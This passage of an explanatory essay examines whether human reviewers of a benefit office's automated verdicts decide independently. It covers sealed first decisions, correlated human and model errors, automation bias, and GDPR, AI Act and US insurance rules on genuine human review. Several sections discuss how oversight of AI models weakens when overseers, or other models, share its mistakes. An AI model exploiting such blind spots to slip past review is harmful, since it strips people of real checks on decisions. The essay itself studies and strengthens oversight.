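| Claims on which they agree | 860 | 900 | 950 |
| Agreed answers that are right | 855 | 875 | 900 |
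| Accuracy of an agreed answer | 99.4% | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| Machine errors that Amara avoids | 45 | 25 | 0 |

With 25 shared errors, at least one of them is wrong on 50 + 100 − 25 = 125 claims, so both are right on 875. They also agree on the 25 that both get wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. In general, if *m* is the machine's error rate, *r* the reviewer's, and *b* the share of claims that both get wrong, then

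agreement = 1 − *m* − *r* + 2*b*

accuracy of an agreed answer = (1 − *m* − *r* + *b*) / (1 − *m* − *r* + 2*b*).

As shared errors increase, Amara and the machine agree more often, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence that a verdict is right. A manager who watched only the agreement rate would therefore prefer the last column. In that column, an agreed verdict is slightly less reliable than the machine's verdicts as a whole, because Amara disagrees with 50 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. Her agreement is evidence for a verdict only if she agrees with a larger share of right verdicts than of wrong ones. With 25 shared errors, she agrees with 92% of the right verdicts and half of the wrong ones. At about 47 shared errors, the two rates are equal and her agreement provides no evidence.

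The log alone is not enough to calculate *b*, but a senior panel can estimate both error rates from a sample. If those rates are 5% and 10% and agreement is 90%, then *b* = (0.90 − 1 + 0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 2.5%, or 25 claims in 1,000.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, warns that raw agreement mostly reflects how accurate the judges are. Two independent judges who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items. The paper therefore uses a version of kappa that calculates chance agreement from the judges' accuracies. For Amara and the machine, chance agreement is 86%, so this kappa is 0 with five shared errors and (0.90 − 0.86) / 0.14 = 0.29 with 25. Cohen's kappa instead calculates chance agreement from how often each judge gives each answer, so Amara scored 0.43 even when her errors were independent of the machine's.

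### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a result about groups that vote on a question with two possible answers. If each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches certainty. Three such judges who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time, and eleven do so 98.8% of the time. A reviewer and a machine do not take a majority vote, but their agreement still adds little unless their errors are at least somewhat independent.

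The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes can be dependent even when voters do not affect one another. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, and a sealed first decision does much the same. But judges who hear the same lying witness, learned the same concepts or sit in the same hot room will still tend to err together.

Even moderate correlation between judges' errors makes it much more common for all of them to be wrong at once. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 judges who were each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2, all 14 were wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5, about once in 66. Someone who saw only the 14 identical answers could not tell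 that they were wrong.

Adding judges can even make a group less accurate. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors can reverse the majority's advantage. If forged payslips fool each official 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three officials will be wrong on 78% of forged claims. The encyclopedia describes a general dilemma that applies here. The officials are competent across all claims, but their errors are correlated because the same forgeries tend to fool them. Their errors may be independent when only forged claims are counted, but on those claims each official is wrong more often than right.

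### Why people and models err together

Two judges can make the same errors without influencing each other, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 160 of the 1,000 claims are ambiguous, and on those Amara is wrong half the time and the machine 30% of the time. If their errors are independent within the ambiguous group, they share 160 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 24 errors. Their few remaining errors fall among the 840 clear claims and rarely coincide, so the total is close to the 25 in the table's middle column.

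*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar concentration in text labelling. It counted a text as clear if two people gave it the same label, then compared 13 models with a third person. In the studies where people were fairly consistent, the models' agreement with that person averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on the others. The models also disagreed more with each other on the texts that divided people.

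Shared instructions are another cause of shared errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without communicating, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Out of a million test inputs, two or more programs failed on 429, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. Officials and a model working from the same badly worded income rule can make the same mistakes for the same reason.

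Shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion but don't necessarily eliminate it. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs.

A model can also learn people's mistakes from its training labels. If officials counted family loans as income for years, a model trained on their decisions will probably do the same, and so will Bruno, who learned the job from those officials.

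Mistakes shared by models and annotators are hard to find because the annotators' labels usually serve as the answer key. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined 46 answers that had been counted as model errors and found that in many of them the annotators had been wrong. It did not check the answers on which models and annotators agreed, and speculated that shared mistakes there were very rare or nonexistent. That seems too hopeful, since comparing models' answers with the labels cannot detect shared mistakes.

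### How much the errors overlap in practice

If human and machine errors were independent, people would do as well on the items a machine gets wrong as they do overall. In three collections of human and machine answers, they do much worse.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written medical cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared lay people with GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long texts and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared lay raters with Anthropic's Sonnet on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe.

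| | People right overall | People right where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zöller and colleagues | 51% | 30–38% |
| Xu and colleagues | 50% | about 29% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 36.7% |

The physicians answered alone and could list several diagnoses, while each lay answer was the majority or most common answer from a small group. Xu and Shi and their colleagues chose material that left room for mistakes, so everyday benefit claims might show a different overlap. But in all three collections, people caught many of the machine's errors, though fewer than independence would predict.

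Two models are usually more strongly correlated with each other than a person is with a model. Shi and colleagues report an error correlation of 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of detecting synthetic legal evidence, found correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and individual models on 999 images, and 0.66 to 0.84 between models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters.

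*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so this overlap may also be growing. If an office replaced Amara with a second model, that model would probably agree with the first more often than she does and catch fewer of its mistakes.

A correlation φ can be converted into a share of joint errors:

*b* = *mr* + φ √[*m*(1 − *m*)*r*(1 − *r*)].

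If Amara's errors correlated with the machine's at 0.41, they would share about 32 errors per 1,000 claims, and an agreed answer would be right 96.5% of the time. The office would have to measure the overlap on its own claims, because the correlation may not carry over from one task to another.

The overlap also depends on what each judge finds difficult. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 breast cancers that either an AI or the human readers had missed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the readers missed. This suggests that the AI and the readers tend to miss different kinds of cancer, but the study included only cases on which they had disagreed, so it cannot show how many cancers both missed.

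### A careful reviewer who saw the verdict first

Without a sealed first decision, the office cannot show that Amara would have reached her answer alone, but that does not mean she rubber-stamped the machine's verdict. On the claim with the March deposit, she had the verdict on her screen from the start, and she still found the employer's name and added up the year.

A single confirmation is very weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Suppose an auditor thinks an official is equally likely to work like Amara, who ends up agreeing with 94.5% of verdicts, or like Celia, who agrees with all of them. After one confirmation, the probability that the official works like Celia is

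1 / (1 + 0.945) = 51.4%,

barely more than before. After 50 confirmations in a row it is 1 / (1 + 0.945⁵⁰), or about 94%. That assumes typical claims and an Amara who agrees just as often when she sees the verdict first. If the 50 claims were all easy, the run would mean much less.

People who see a machine's output sometimes resist it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that an AI acting as first reader had correctly marked. These dismissals were mistakes, but they show that the readers did not approve every mark. The law students who reviewed debt cases with an AI assistant did better and caught most of its errors.

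Shi and colleagues also gave some raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a reason. On the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, these raters were right 20.6% of the time, against 36.7% for raters without help. The help seems to have prevented many useful corrections, but not all. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers could not establish that they had assigned raters at random. The display also did not identify Sonnet's preferred answer, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky picks.

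A reviewer who sees the verdict first can still show in other ways that she took care. If Amara writes that the same employer also paid the applicant in June, and June isn't in the machine's explanation, she probably found that in the file. Planted cases can test whether she catches wrong verdicts while they are on her screen. But neither rules out anchoring. Bruno also read the bank statement and could honestly say he had made up his own mind.

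### When the machine is the better judge

A critic could object that independence is the wrong goal if the machine is more accurate than the reviewer. Results from Xu and colleagues support this objection. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of their questions and groups of people on 49.9%, and the best method of choosing between the model's answers and the groups' answers reached only 69.3%.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access would probably have scored higher by copying its answers.

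The critic has a point about the accuracy of a single decision. An office with no time to reopen the file should take the machine's answer over Amara's. The protocol allows this because the first decision does not have to take effect.

Finding the machine's errors is a different task, and a less accurate reviewer can still be good at it. For each reviewer, the table shows how many of the machine's 50 errors per 1,000 claims are among the claims on which the two disagree.

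| Reviewer | Disagreements | Machine errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 90%, independent errors | 140 | 45 |
| Right on 90%, 25 shared errors | 100 | 25 |
| Right on 70%, independent errors | 320 | 35 |
| Tosses a coin | 500 | 25 |
| Copies the verdict | 0 | 0 |

In a random sample of the machine's verdicts, one in 20 is wrong. Among the verdicts that disagree with a reviewer who is right on only 70% of claims, one in nine is wrong, so a third reader who starts there will find errors about twice as fast. Starting with the verdicts that disagree with a coin flip is no better than picking at random, because the coin is independent of the machine but has no information about which claims are true.

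The benefit shrinks as the machine improves. If the machine were right on 99.5% of claims, Amara would disagree with it on 104, and only four or five of those would be machine errors. An office might reasonably decide that so few errors do not justify a full human review of every claim, and use the protocol on a sample instead.

Someone must also work out which disagreements reveal a machine error, and this has proved difficult. In the dataset Shi and colleagues used, a perfect way of choosing between the human's and the machine's answers would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with models. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two judges. Zöller and colleagues did better by pooling ranked lists of diagnoses,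 and found that adding a physician improved the results even when the models beat the average physician. In the benefit office, a third reader can recheck the bank statement, which should be a better guide than anyone's stated confidence, but these experiments did not test that.

The critic's premise also depends on independent judgements. The office knows that its machine is right on 95% of claims only because somebody worked out the true answers without copying them from the machine. Without independent first decisions, the office would lose its early warning if the machine got worse.

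The objection is stronger for questions that people can hardly answer unaided, because their first decision may be little better than chance. In a study at Google DeepMind, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check facts in AI outputs. Showing them an AI's label, explanation and confidence led to over-reliance, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. An office could let reviewers see such evidence before they seal their first decision, but this carries the same risk of shared errors as a machine-written summary.

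Accuracy also does not settle who is responsible. A machine that is right on 95% of claims may still refuse 25 eligible applicants in every 1,000, and each of them can reasonably ask who decided and why. If the office has told its officials to follow the machine, the people who adopted that policy decided, and it would be unfair to present Celia's click as her own judgement. If the office says that Bruno decided, it should be able to show what he contributed. His record contains the answer he gave without seeing the verdict, and the fact in the bank statement that changed his mind.

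## What the law asks of human review and what a sealed record would show

The EU's data protection and AI rules and the insurance laws of Arizona and California use words such as "solely" and "independent" to require that the human part of a decision be genuine. None of them requires a reviewer to decide before seeing the machine's verdict, but the housing-benefit office may have to prove to a regulator or a court that its review was genuine.

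### Decisions "based solely" on a machine

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. European data protection regulators give the denial of housing benefit as an example of a legal effect. The article does not apply to the claims Bruno reviews if his review counts as human involvement. Otherwise, the office may automate these decisions only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the applicant has explicitly consented. The applicant must also be able to contest the result and have a person look at it.

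Regulators warn in their guidance that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. An employee routinely applying the machine's results without influencing them does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators also tell organisations to record how far a person is involved and at what stage.

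An ordinary log shows an official's influence only where she overrules the machine, which Amara does on 55 of her 1,000 claims. Sealed first decisions show that, of the other 945, she had reached the machine's answer before seeing it on 860 and switched to it after seeing it on 85. Celia's first decisions match the machine's no more often than they would by chance, and she adopts its answer whenever they differ.

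A standard that requires only influence is easy to meet. Dimitri, who approves everyone, meets it by overruling all 100 of the machine's refusals, even though this lowers the accuracy of the decisions from 95% to 90%. The EDPS, which says it is not interpreting the law, more strictly defines oversight as effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Amara meets that standard, since 96.7% of her final decisions are right. To show this, the office needs the true answers but not her first decisions.

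The leading case on Article 22, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is about credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but not how it had weighted her data, and said its customers made the actual decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise an agency could avoid Article 22 by treating the score as a preparatory step, and OQ could not get an explanation from the lender, because lenders generally don't have one.

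As the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice did not ask whether loan officers would have refused the same people without the score. It therefore based a legal conclusion on much the same kind of figure as the 95% for VioGén, which could not show whether police officers had used their own judgement.

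The ruling does not settle the benefit office's position, because it concerned an agency that passed its score to someone else, while the office runs its own machine. But a regulator could still ask whether the machine's verdict plays what the Court called a "determining role", and sealed first decisions would be direct evidence on that question. They would be less useful to a bank, which buys the score for information it does not have, because a loan officer who had to decide without the score would know less about the applicant.

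The CJEU also repeated that whoever is responsible for the data must be able to show that they comply with the GDPR's basic principles, including lawfulness. If a regulator suspected rubber-stamping, an office that could produce only a column of "confirmed" entries would find it hard to show compliance.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the test so that a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Earlier guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office warned that reviewers who routinely agree with a system, and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, may in effect be making automated decisions. First decisions would help Amara show that she had assessed the claims, but they would not show that a manager would have let her act on her assessment.

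### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14* as of 27 July 2026, reviewers must be "enabled" to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be enabled "to remain aware" of automation bias.

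Bruno could take a training course on automation bias, become aware of the bias, and still be anchored by the next verdict he sees. A commit-before-reveal log would show how often officials abandon correct answers for wrong verdicts, which is more than the article requires. A rise in disagreement between officials' initial answers and the machine's verdicts could also alert the office to a malfunction.

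An office could not be sure that such figures would satisfy a regulator. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is still hard to define when oversight is truly effective or when overseers recognise their own automation bias.

The requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The 2027 date probably applies to the benefit office's machine. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments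 Enter Into Force*, another law firm's summary, specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. This includes Article 14, which is in Section 2.

The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. National or EU law can waive this two-person requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

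"Separately" most naturally means that the two people work apart from each other. On that reading, both may still start from a pair of faces that the system has declared a match. The second check then adds little if both people accept the same false matches.

Sealed decisions would show whether each officer had recorded an answer before learning the other's. Hiding the system's answer from the officers is harder, because the rule applies only to matches, so a request for review tells them that the system found one.

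### Insurers in Arizona and California

American health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires the insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" first. The director must exercise "independent medical judgment" and may not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The governor approved the law in May 2025, and it took effect after 30 June 2026.

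The law does not mention AI. An earlier version before the Arizona Legislature would have banned using AI to deny a claim on medical grounds, but the ban is not in the final text. The law's phrase "any other source" is broader than AI, since it covers a nurse's recommendation as well as a program's. But a director who reads the recommendation first and then thinks about the case does not break the rule, because "solely" allows some reliance.

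Arizona's law comes closer than the other texts to describing what a sealed first decision records. If a director seals "deny", with a reason from the patient's file, before seeing any recommendation, the insurer has good evidence that she did not rely solely on a recommendation. But the law has her review "the denial", so she knows before she opens the file that the proposed answer is to deny. The insurer could hide this only by also sending her requests it intended to approve, which the law does not require.

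ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* describes a separate Arizona rule about records, under which a medical director who refuses to authorise treatment in advance no longer has to sign the written denial, but the insurer must keep internal records that identify the director responsible. Identifying the director does not show how they reached the decision.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, explicitly names AI. It does not allow an insurer's software to deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that judgement, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. A first decision that cites the patient's history would help to show that the reviewer considered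 it. The insurer would need other documents to prove the reviewer's licence and competence.

### Authority, time and competence

An official can seal an honest first decision and still have no power to act on it. Suppose a manager forbids changes to the machine's verdicts, as some managers did in Poland's job centres. Amara would then seal her own answer and, whenever it differed from the machine's verdict, enter the verdict as her final decision. The log would show her deferring to the machine in every disagreement, as Celia does by choice. A regulator could still tell the two apart by their first decisions, and so would have a reason to ask for the manager's instructions. A verdict-first log would have given the regulator little reason to ask.

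Staffing plans and daily targets are better evidence than the log of whether an official had enough time. To assess her competence, the office can use her training records and the accuracy of her first decisions, including those on planted cases.

### When the record counts against the reviewer

A patient's or applicant's lawyer can use the same log to show that the reviewer saw a correct warning and rejected it. To study how that looks to a jury, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked members of the public to read a short description of an invented lawsuit against a radiologist and say who should win.

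Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the researchers' first large experiment, with more than 1,300 people. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 participants read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

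| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | half |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its "normal" results are wrong | one-third |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly three-quarters |

A second experiment, published in March 2026, varied only how the radiologist worked with the AI. In every case, the AI found the bleed and the radiologist ultimately rejected its finding. One group of mock jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it. The other group read that the radiologist had looked at the scan alone, received the AI's finding and looked again. This is the sequence of a commit-before-reveal protocol, but without a sealed record.

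AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 people (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist did one reading, and 74 of 140 (53%) did when the radiologist did two. From these counts, the true difference is plausibly between 11 and 33 percentage points. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the counts give about 41%.

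The result is encouraging for reviewers who decide first, but it does not show that jurors valued the independence of the first reading. The second radiologist had also looked twice, so people may have thought her more diligent. The study did not ask people for their reasons, and it had no comparison group that read about a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the AI's finding. The participants also answered online after reading a short text, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Bernstein described a trade-off to AJMC (2026), since reading every scan twice takes longer.

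A real log would contain more than these descriptions did. It might show that the radiologist spent eight seconds on the second look, or gave no reason for rejecting the AI's finding. A lawyer could then argue that she had merely clung to her first answer.

Sealing also creates a risk that verdict-first review does not. Suppose a radiologist first records a bleed, sees that the AI found none and changes her answer to "no bleed". An ordinary log would show only that she and the AI agreed, and mock jurors were fairly lenient when both had made the same mistake. The sealed record would show that she found the bleed and then changed her answer. Neither experiment tested how people judge such a change.

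Fear of such evidence can distort decisions. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists have reasons not to disagree with an AI, because a mistaken disagreement will be used against them. Patients then get unnecessary follow-up tests. The EDPS also notes that operators may not overrule a system for fear that it later proves right. If a radiologist expects a lawyer to read her first decision too, she may start marking doubtful scans as suspicious before she sees any verdict, and the record will no longer show what she really thought.

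Telling a court how often the machine is wrong may give reviewers some protection, as it did with the mock jurors, but the office has to give the error rate for the kind of decision the reviewer overruled. A quarter of its machine's refusals are wrong, so overruling one is much less reckless than it may look to a court told only that the machine is right on 95% of all claims.

The applicant may also find the record useful. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to personal data about them, which probably includes Bruno's first decision that she was eligible. If he then refused her claim and the only reason on file was that the machine disagreed, she would have a strong argument on appeal. If he had instead given the reason that the payer on 12 March was her employer, she would have to answer that.
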